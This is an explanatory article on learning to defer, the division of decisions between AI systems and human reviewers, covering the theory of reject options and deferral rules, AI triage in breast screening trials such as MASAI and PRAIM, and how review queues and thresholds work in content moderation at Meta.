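# Learning to defer in medical diagnosis and content moderation: why the handover between AI and human reviewers is rarely optimised

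## What it means to hand a case from an AI to a person

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between an AI system and a person. It involves training a rule for assigning each case to one or the other, using records of where each was right or wrong. Medical diagnosis and content moderation are two standard examples, because people in both fields already work alongside AI systems.

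In a breast screening programme, an AI system might read a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and return a score, say 0.30, for the chance of cancer. On a social platform, a classifier might score a post reported as hate speech for the chance that it breaks the rules. The system's designer has to choose how each case is then decided. The AI's output can stand as the decision, and the woman gets an all-clear letter or the post stays up. A reviewer (a radiologist or other clinician, or a content moderator) can decide without seeing the score. Or the reviewer can decide with the score on the screen, as an AI-assisted reviewer.

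The handover rule determines whether the AI or the reviewer decides a given case. A trained component that applies this rule is a router, though research papers often call it a rejector.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the possible arrangements slightly differently, into assistance, delegation and combination. In assistance, which they describe as by far the most popular workflow, a person consults the software and then decides, as a radiologist does. Delegation is the handover itself. In their example, content moderation, a model usually detects the obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones. In combination, a formula or a vote merges the person's and the model's answers. Astronomers have used it to find supernovae from the classifications of volunteers and a neural network. Combination saves no reviewer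 time on the cases it covers, because it needs the reviewer's answer on every one.

Showing a reviewer the AI's output can do harm, because a wrong prediction can pull the reviewer away from a right answer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whether to show it as a decision to make for each case. The value of the information is the reduction it brings in the reviewer's expected error, which can be negative. If the budget covers only a share of cases, the best policy is to show the information where its value is highest, and never where it is negative. Nobody observes the same reviewer deciding the same case fresh both with and without the information, so its value has to be estimated by comparing reviewers who saw it with reviewers who did not.

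### Scoring the AI and the reviewer

Scoring these decisions requires a ground truth, the answer they are compared against. This could be a biopsy result for the mammogram or an expert ruling on the platform's policy for the post. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases, such as cancers or rule-breaking posts, that a decision maker calls positive. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases, such as healthy women or permitted posts, that a decision maker calls negative.

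Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 have cancer. An AI that flags 9 of the 10, and also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is also 90%. A program that cleared every woman would have an accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance when positives are rare, but the example below uses it because it makes the arithmetic of handover easier to explain.

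Both measures also depend on where someone sets the cut-off. If the AI flags every image above a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5, it will usually find more cancers and raise more false alarms.

An AI's scores are calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 80%, about 80% are positive. Nalisnick and colleagues give a more general definition, in which cases are divided into groups and each case's score must equal the average probability of the outcome in its group. In the screening example, a program that gave every woman a score of 1% would be calibrated if all the women formed one group, but it would be useless for picking out anyone. At the other extreme, each case is its own group, and its score equals the true probability given the information available to the AI. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, so a claim that an AI "is calibrated" means little unless the groups are specified.

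A confidence threshold turns the AI's scores into a handover rule. With two possible outcomes, the rule usually has two cut-offs. For example, the AI might clear every case that scores below 0.2, flag every case above 0.8, and pass the rest to a reviewer. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to a reviewer, so if 150 of 1,000 mammograms score between the cut-offs, the rate is 15%. Two handover rules are best compared at the same deferral rate, because otherwise a difference in results may come only from the amount of human work each one uses.

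### The reject option

C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, published the theory behind confidence thresholds in 1957, in a paper on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. The paper is reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and misreading a digit on a cheque is expensive, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned the largest loss to a misreading, a smaller one to a reject and the smallest to a correct reading, then derived the system with the lowest expected loss.

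*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that the machine should reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below 1 − t. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct reading has a loss of 0, t is the loss from a reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-outcome version with a rejection loss of 0.2, which gives the cut-offs used above. The AI should answer "positive" above 0.8, answer "negative" below 0.2, and abstain in between. At a score of 0.7, answering "positive" carries a 30% chance of error and so an expected loss of 0.3, while abstaining has a loss of only 0.2. Scores of 0.88 and 0.96 are both above the cut-off, so the AI should answer in either case.

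Abstaining has a drawback even when inspection is cheap, because some of the rejected patterns would have been read correctly. Chow showed that the curve plotting errors against rejects has a slope of −t at any point, where t is the rejection threshold, so at t = 0.2 a hundred further rejects remove about twenty errors. The early rejects remove the most errors, and each later batch removes fewer. With two possible answers, the rate never exceeds one error per two rejects, since even a pure guess is right half the time.

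*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a later survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. It may abstain because a case is ambiguous (ambiguity rejection), such as a faint shadow that could be a tumour or ordinary tissue, or because an image is unlike those in the training data (novelty rejection), perhaps because it comes from a new scanner. A threshold on the score catches novel images only if the score drops on them, which isn't guaranteed.

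None of this theory covers what happens after the system rejects a pattern. Chow mentions that the pattern goes to a rescan or to manual inspection, but says no more about it. His 1957 paper lets the penalty for a reject vary by character and his 1970 rule uses one uniform penalty, but neither makes the penalty depend on how well the inspector reads that particular pattern. This was probably harmless for cheques, because a clerk looking at a smudged 7 will nearly always see a 7. But radiologists miss cancers and moderators misjudge slang, and they do so more often on some cases than on others.

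### From the AI's doubt to relative skill

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added the reviewer's skill to the rule for handing over a case and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the rare kind without pigment. Under the reject option, the model should abstain whenever it suspects that kind. But if the doctor who receives the case is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable answer. Conversely, when the doctor knows an illness very well, the model should hand over the case even if it is fairly sure of its own answer.

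Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the general rule for the case where all errors count equally. Write x for what the AI can see of a case, Y for the true answer and M for the reviewer's answer. The best policy hands the case over when

max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where the maximum runs over the possible answers y. On the left is the probability that the AI's best answer is right, and on the right the probability that the reviewer is right on a case like this one. Chow's rule has only the left-hand side and compares it with a constant. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) draws the same line between the two traditions: work on abstention studies how confidence relates to the quality of the intervention, and work on deferral studies how the model's errors relate to the expert's.

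An example with invented figures shows how much the two rules can differ. Half of all cases are type A, on which the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 60%. The other half are type B, on which the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 97%. Type A might be images of very dense breast tissue, which are hard for everybody, and type B images on which experience helps the reviewer. The AI is calibrated, so its confidence is 70% on A and 90% on B.

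| Who decides | Type A correct | Type B correct | Deferral rate | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewer alone | 60% | 97% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Reviewer takes A, AI keeps B | 60% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Reviewer takes B, AI keeps A | 70% | 97% | 50% | 83.5% |

A confidence threshold anywhere between 70% and 90% produces the third row. It sends the reviewer every case on which the AI is least sure, and the result is less accurate than either of them working alone. It is even less accurate than assigning each case by coin toss, which would also send half the cases to the reviewer and score 79.25%. The threshold correctly picks out the AI's weak cases, but the reviewer is weak on them too and does worse than the AI, so every hundred cases handed over result in ten fewer correct answers.

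The AI is already right on nine in ten type B cases, but handing them to the reviewer gains seven more correct answers per hundred. The combined score of 83.5% beats both the AI alone and the reviewer alone, which researchers call complementarity. The deferral rate is 50% in both rows, so the 8.5-point gap between them comes entirely from the choice of cases. The AI's doubt about a case does not show that the reviewer will do better on it. Better calibration would not fix the threshold, because the scores in the example are already calibrated and the threshold leaves out the reviewer's accuracy.

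The AI's doubt is a good guide to which cases to hand over if the reviewer is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose the reviewer still averages 78.5% but does equally well on both types. Handing over A then gives 84.25% and handing over B only 74.25%, so the threshold is the right rule. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the reject option, once the penalty for handing over is adjusted to match. Anyone who expects a confidence threshold to be optimal is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the reviewer is about equally good at everything.

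The comparison can also include reviewer time. Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty for each handover on top of the penalty for the reviewer's errors. In the example, the reviewer is seven percentage points more accurate on type B, so handing those cases over is worthwhile as long as the penalty for one review is less than 0.07 of the penalty for an error. When errors differ in seriousness, as a missed cancer and a needless recall do, the rule compares expected losses instead of chances of being right.

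Madras and colleagues also tested the idea, though on simulated people, because real records of decisions were hard to obtain. They trained a second classifier to stand in for the reviewer and gave it information that the AI lacked. One dataset concerned reoffending by criminal defendants in the United States, the other the health of insured patients. In the most telling trial, they made the stand-in unreliable on one subgroup, younger defendants or male patients, by flipping its answers there 30% of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the AI. On the defendants, the trained rule still beat a reject option at every deferral rate, and the best versions beat both the AI and the stand-in. It did this by handing over more of the subgroup on which the stand-in was reliable, which a rule that saw only the AI's score could not do. This is decent evidence that the mechanism works, but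 it says little about how much it would gain in a clinic, since a weakness that follows a recorded variable such as age is about the easiest kind for a router to find.

Real reviewers are harder to predict, partly because they can draw on information the AI lacks, which is also a reason to consult them. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a study of handover in glaucoma screening, starts from the observation that AI systems and clinicians are both imperfect and that their errors may be complementary. Some of that complementarity comes from information the AI never receives, such as a doctor's years of experience with a patient or a moderator's familiarity with a local joke. If the AI already made ideal use of the information it had, a person could outperform it only by using information it didn't have. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the router has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases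 on which each side does better, and that this becomes unattainable when the person relies on information the system cannot observe.

In the example, the gain depends on whether the router can distinguish type A from type B. Suppose the types could be distinguished only from earlier films, not from the image or the score, and that the reviewer could open those films but the router could not. The router would then have to treat all the cases as a single pool, on which the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 78.5%, so its best policy would be to hand over no cases.

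## How human review is attached to diagnostic AI

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice known as double reading. If the two disagree or find a scan difficult, radiologists decide in a consensus meeting or by arbitration whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis that estimates it finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 people screened. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Most designs for using AI in screening are therefore meant to save some of the second readings. They differ in what the AI outputs and in how much a radiologist still has to read.

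### One reader or two

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, researchers used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read a scan. A program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. The scale puts roughly a tenth of scans at each score, so a 10 means the scan is among the riskiest tenth or so, not that the woman probably has cancer. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two. The table shows what the radiologists found among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, according to the interim safety analysis by Lång and colleagues.

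| AI score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologist could see the score from the start. She first read the images unmarked and then, for scores of 8 and above, turned on marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. At a score of 10, the second radiologist also saw the first one's opinion, which is normal practice in that region. Scans above 9.8, about the top 1%, carried an extra flag, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The few scans that got no score because the software failed went to ordinary double reading.

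Under this rule the AI never decides a case. The rule sets how many people read a scan, all of them with AI assistance. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the recall decision with radiologists keeps false alarms down and avoids the unsettled legal position of an AI that reads alone.

The cut-off of 10 was based on earlier studies of the same software version on old scans. In those studies, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers scored 10, as did 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The 9.8 cut-off was based on the distribution of scores in the local population.

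Between 10% and 13% of the cancers that screening had caught scored below 10. Under the new rule, women with such scores would lose their second reader, which could lead to missed cancers. Of the 244 cancers in the interim data, single readers found 36 (14.8%) among women with scores below 10, so there is no sign that they missed many.

MASAI's triage needs only one cut-off, not the usual two, because cancer is rare. Radiologists found cancer in only 7% of the women with a score of 10, and in 28% of those in the flagged top 1%. Even the scans that the AI rates as most suspicious are therefore uncertain, so ranking scans by risk is much the same as ranking them by uncertainty.

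### The results of MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial's software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found for the whole trial. The AI group's scans took 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. The reduction was slightly larger than expected because only 7.2% of scans scored 10, rather than a tenth. Nobody measured reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimate that at 50 scans an hour the AI group's lower workload saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work up to the interim analysis.

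Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers against 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, the AI group found fewer cases of invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 against 40). That difference could easily be due to chance, but this pathway might do worse on this specific type of cancer.

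Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if fewer dangerous ones are missed, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI pathway non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the pathway narrowly met that criterion.

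The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports derived from the ratio. Its data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, repeats the 12% figure but correctly labels it nonsignificant.

Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, and a specificity of 98.5% in both. They counted a cancer as missed if it turned up as an interval cancer, and the rates above work out at about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Sensitivity is then 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the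 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but 65 more were recorded in the AI group. Some of the difference may be chance. Some will be cancers that the AI group's radiologists caught early and that will be found in the control group at a later round. Others might never have harmed the woman, which would make them overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue). This is evidence against a large amount of overdiagnosis, but only later screening rounds can show how much there was.

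The triage rule's own contribution is also hard to determine, because MASAI both removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers scores and marks. Lång and colleagues intended low scores to make radiologists slower to recall, and high scores to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. No group in the trial had double reading with AI marks, or single reading without them. The trial is good evidence that the two changes together do no worse than double reading in a unit with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. It can't show that 10 was the right cut-off, or that the AI score was the right basis for triage.

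### AI in place of the second reader

In another design, one radiologist reads every scan and the AI replaces the second. An AI score above a cut-off counts as a vote to recall, and if the AI and the radiologist disagree, other radiologists decide. The cut-off therefore affects both how many cancers the AI picks up and how many scans go to arbitration.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed the scans of about 55,000 women, so the team could compare the AI and one radiologist with the usual pair on the same scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a scan above a preset risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI and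 one radiologist found 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did. This gain is smaller than MASAI's, but the comparison is cleaner because the radiologists did not see the AI's output at their first reading.

A much larger test began in the United Kingdom in November 2026, when the health service invited the first women to the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial is planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and aims to find out whether most images could need one specialist instead of two. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) had already stated that the technology lets one specialist do the job "safely and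 efficiently", although the trial is still testing whether it does.

EDITH tests more than replacing the second reader with AI. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups and a target of 660,000 women. The first group gets standard double reading. In the second, a radiologist or other trained reader looks at the scan first, and the AI then checks for cancers that this reader might have missed. In the third, the triage group, the AI goes first and sends scans with a low likelihood of cancer to one reader and those with a high likelihood to two, much as in MASAI. If readers disagree over recall, a third expert or a panel arbitrates. In the triage group, scans with a very high AI score go to arbitration whatever the readers thought, whereas MASAI's radiologists could dismiss flagged scans and did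 not recall most of the women concerned. At least one person looks at every scan in all three groups.

Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product and runs all three arrangements, switching between them by clinic day. The registry entry gives no cut-offs, but it lists one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure the trial's designers took from MASAI, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 as acceptable. The main analysis will come before the data on interval cancers are in, so for some time the results will show how many cancers each arrangement finds but not how many it misses.

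Replacing a human reader with AI saves less than a full reading per scan, because disagreements create extra work. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports on a British study by Imperial College London, Google and others. Among 50,000 women, more scans went to arbitration, but the total workload still fell.

### Tags and flags in the worklist

AI output can also change the order in which radiologists read scans, or how closely they look, without reducing how much they read. Alongside its triage, MASAI used an extra flag to mark the riskiest scans in the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their cases, so that they could get to those scans quickly. The flagged scans were 1.2% of the total and contained 55.7% of the cancers that the AI group's radiologists found in the interim data. Hospitals use similar flags for emergencies such as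 pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

The German PRAIM study relied on tags and alerts alone. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites whose scans all got the usual two independent readings. The software, made by Vara, put a "normal" tag in the worklist on scans with very low scores. For scans with very high scores, it had a "safety net." The radiologist first read the scan without help, and if she judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Scans with scores in between carried no AI output.

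Vara's system uses one model to tag scans as normal, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, and another to trigger the safety net, tuned to raise as few false alarms as possible. The cut-offs were set using older German scans, at levels where about 60% of scans would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In use, 56.7% were tagged normal and 1.5% triggered the safety net.

Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about as many women. In the AI group, the safety net flagged 3,959 scans. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these unsuspicious and so saw the alert. They changed their minds about 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This shows fairly directly that the AI and the radiologists miss different cancers, although the other radiologist in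 the pair might have caught some of the 204 anyway.

The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than MASAI's because it was not randomised. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the Vara viewer, and some used it to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis, weighting the data by which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. The unweighted rates are 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the 17.6% difference depends on the correction being right. They tested the correction in several ways and it held up. Some of the authors are affiliated with Vara.

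The tags did save time. The median reading took 16 seconds for a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds for one without a tag.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

PRAIM's combination of tags and alerts comes from a design called decision referral, which in its full form uses two confidence cut-offs. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leibig and colleagues in which this arrangement did better on old scans than either the AI or the radiologists alone. In the live German programme, radiologists still read every scan.

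Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Skipping these scans would have missed 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers.

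The calculation somewhat overstates the AI's performance because it counts a cancer under a normal tag only if a radiologist found it. Cancers that everyone missed will appear in the follow-up. Radiologists may also look less carefully at scans with the tag. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, where they submitted their readings without the AI viewer. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose their own scans, so the difference may not reflect less careful reading. If it does, a simulation based on what radiologists found after seeing the tag understates what they would find without it.

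A Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, described in Yao and Chae's *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), goes further by proposing that the AI read first and pass only the scans it rates as high-risk to a radiologist. On past scans, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had caught. Giving every scan one reader instead of two saves at most half the reading, so a 70% cut means that no radiologist reads many of the scans. This approach matters most in countries with no second reading to cut, such as the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as Louis, Wakelin and colleagues note in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (2026).

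An AI score can also decide who gets a further test. In the Swedish trial reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers took women whom radiologists had already cleared and invited those with the top 6.9% of AI scores to join a trial of extra MRI scans. MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss, but it is expensive and there are too few qualified staff, so screening programmes need a way to choose who gets it. This use of AI adds human work after the radiologists have finished, whereas using AI to clear normal scans reduces it.

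### What sets the cut-offs

All these rules act on the AI's risk score. Where the researchers explain a cut-off, they mostly express it as a share of scans. In MASAI it is the riskiest tenth, and in PRAIM 60% are tagged normal and 1.5% trigger an alert. Evidence about cancers also supports the choice, as with the retrospective studies behind MASAI's score of 10, but a share of scans is in effect a workload target, because a programme can use it to estimate how much reading to expect.

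The effect of a cut-off chosen this way can change with a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one commercial model on the same task. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had caught, and the newer one to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45%. A rule requiring double reading at a score of 10 would therefore apply to a different set of women after an update. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM.

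None of the published rules includes an estimate of how accurate the readers are on particular kinds of scan. MASAI comes closest, since it allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, but that requirement excluded one of the 16 radiologists and did not take the kind of scan into account. PRAIM's cut-offs depend only on the AI's scores, ScreenTrustCAD used a preset risk score, and the registry entry for EDITH describes triage by the AI's estimate of the likelihood of cancer. A rule of the kind Mozannar and Sontag describe would also need the reader's chance of being right. CoDoC, a research system, implements such a rule by learning from clinicians' past decisions when to defer.

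The omission matters less in screening than it would elsewhere. A second reader can find a missed cancer only if there is one, and MASAI's radiologists found just six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so risk is a reasonable proxy for the value of a second reading. Risk is a poorer guide within the score-10 group, where two readers review every scan, whether it shows a mass that any radiologist would see or a faint distortion that half of them would miss. It is also a poor guide to cancers that the AI scores low and that some radiologists are better than others at spotting, because those scans go to whoever happens to be reading.

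Screening programmes hold some of the records that a better rule would need. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently. Eisemann and colleagues knew which pair had read each scan, but used this only to correct for the radiologists' choice of viewer. The EDITH trial will record readers' performance, experience, reading volume and time on task, as well as the women's age and breast density. It plans to report these as outcomes, but its triage rule does not use them.

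## How human review is attached to content moderation

Human reviewers never see most of the posts on a large social platform, whereas at least one radiologist looked at every scan in the breast screening trials. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, and glancing at each for one second would take more than six weeks without a break. The handover rule therefore usually determines whether a reviewer sees a post at all.

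### The route of a single post

The most detailed public description of a moderation pipeline comes from Meta, Facebook's parent company. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that the company used to plan its human review. Lykouris and Weng summarise industry practice from that paper and a second by Meta researchers, Avadhanula and colleagues (2022), which explains how the scores work.

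Suppose a user posts a comment that might be hate speech. Several classifiers score it, and the system rescales their scores and takes the highest as its estimate of how harmful the comment is. The system removes the comment if the estimate is above an upper threshold and leaves it up if the estimate is below a lower one. Anything in between joins a queue for a reviewer, who can clear it, take it down or pass it to someone else. MASAI needed only one threshold, but a platform can add an upper one because its classifiers score some posts with near certainty.

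Some posts reach reviewers by other routes. Any user can report a post, and a report about a whole page can create separate review tasks for the posts on it. Facebook also has people check some of the posts that its classifiers have flagged. In a case study by Makhijani and colleagues, which posts they checked depended on the type of content, the number of views and whether the classifier's score fell below a set level. The more posts reviewers checked in the simulation, the fewer severe violations were misclassified.

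The last stage is appeal. A user whose post is removed can contest the decision, and at Meta a person has usually decided the case, according to World Journal's Chinese-language article *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*. An appeal works as a second handover rule, triggered by the user instead of a score, so it can correct a wrong removal only if the user contests it. When the system wrongly leaves a harmful post up, the person who posted it has no reason to appeal, so a second review depends mostly on other users reporting it.

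Makhijani and colleagues cite Facebook's claim that it identified about 95% of hate speech before any user reported it. That figure can only cover hate speech that somebody eventually found, so it would leave out a post that scored below the lower threshold and that nobody reported.

### Rationing reviewer time

Facebook calls each review task a job. It groups similar jobs into queues, for example all suspected hate speech from one country. Reviewers can work only on queues that match their skills, such as the languages they read. A job can take a few seconds or many minutes.

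When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue for her and gives her the highest-priority job in it. One measure of priority is what Facebook calls review value, the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the violation is and how long the review will take. A post about to go viral therefore goes ahead of an equally harmful one that few people will see.

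Makhijani and colleagues give a formula for monitoring viral posts on topics of special interest:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are a classifier's probabilities that the post concerns civic matters, health or COVID, and the w's are weights that the platform chooses. With every weight at 4, a post that is certainly about health gets four times its normal priority, and a post with a 25% chance of being about health gets no boost. In the simulations, weights of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, while coverage of viral posts overall fell only modestly. Another formula adds a term that grows with waiting time, so that less urgent jobs still meet their deadlines.

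Ranking the queues raises a similar problem. If reviewers always take the most important queue first, the others may never be reviewed. The alternative is to give each group of queues a fixed share of the work. In a simulation of 51 queues, strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, and a 60:40 split achieved more when there were enough reviewers to get past the top group. The better rule therefore depends on staffing, which varies through the day as reviewers log on and off. The number of jobs also varies, for instance when an election produces a surge of reports.

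Small changes in workload can have large effects when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas from centres in India and the Philippines:

| | Reviewer hours available | Hours of work | Share of time in use | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

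The work rose by about 3%, but the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22. After the move, reviewers had only 7 spare hours to catch up after a busy spell, down from 59. Any rule that sends more posts to people can therefore delay everything else in the same queue, and harmful posts may gain views while they wait.

None of these formulas includes the reviewer's accuracy. The system checks that a reviewer is qualified for a queue but does not estimate how likely she is to be right about a particular kind of post. For future work, Makhijani and colleagues suggest matching posts with reviewers who have made good decisions on similar ones, though they warn that waiting for the best reviewer would slow decisions down. Facebook already had some of the data, because a system called CLARA estimated reviewers' error rates from their past decisions. The company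 used CLARA to combine several reviewers' answers on the same post.

### What a threshold on the average misses

Lykouris and Weng make a different criticism of the two-threshold rule, that it ignores how much posts of the same type vary. In their model, every post has a cost for each period that it stays up, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is worth having on the platform. The AI sees only a post's type, so even with unlimited data it could learn only how costs vary within that type. The threshold rule uses only the type's average cost.

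An invented example shows why the spread matters. Type A posts are mild insults. Half are slightly harmful, with a harm score of +0.2, and half are harmless banter, scored −0.2. Type B posts quote violent threats. A quarter are real threats, scored +4, and the rest are valuable news reports or warnings, scored −4.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the post is harmful | 50% | 25% |
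| Average cost | 0 | −2 |
| Expected loss if the AI leaves it up | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected loss if the AI removes it | 0.1 | 3 |
| Avoidable loss | 0.1 | 1 |

If the AI leaves all type B posts up, a quarter of them do harm of 4, an average loss of 1 per post. If it removes them all, the platform loses three-quarters of 4, or 3. Leaving them up is the better policy, and its loss of 1 is what a perfect reviewer could avoid by removing only the real threats. In general, the avoidable loss of a type is the smaller of the two expected losses:

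r = min( E[max(c, 0)], E[max(−c, 0)] )

where c is the cost of a post and E denotes the average over posts of that type.

Suppose the platform sends posts to a reviewer if their average cost is between −1 and +1. Type A, with an average of 0, goes to the reviewer, and type B, with an average of −2, stays up without review. With 100 posts of each type and time for 100 reviews, this rule reduces the total loss from 110 to 100. Reviewing type B instead would reduce it to 10, because although the AI is wrong more often on type A, each mistake on type B adds twenty times as much loss.

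The threshold fails here even though the reviewer is always right, because the stakes differ. In the earlier mammogram example, it failed because the reviewer's accuracy varied. Lykouris and Weng agree that reviewing the borderline posts is right when costs are normally distributed with the same spread for every type. Without such a condition, an average cost near zero does not show that a review is worthwhile.

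The criticism applies less well to Meta's actual system than to the simple rule. According to Lykouris and Weng's own summary, Avadhanula and colleagues score severity on a scale where a harmless post counts as zero, so harmless posts cannot cancel out harmful ones. On that scale, type B averages 1 and type A 0.1, so a system that reviewed the highest scores first would review type B before type A. But it would mistakenly put a type that is harmful 90% of the time ahead of both, even though the AI could remove those posts with little risk of error, unless their score was high enough to trigger automatic removal.

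Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to reviewers' workload. On a quiet night, reviewers sit idle while some posts just outside the thresholds go unchecked. During a surge, the thresholds send reviewers more posts than they can read.

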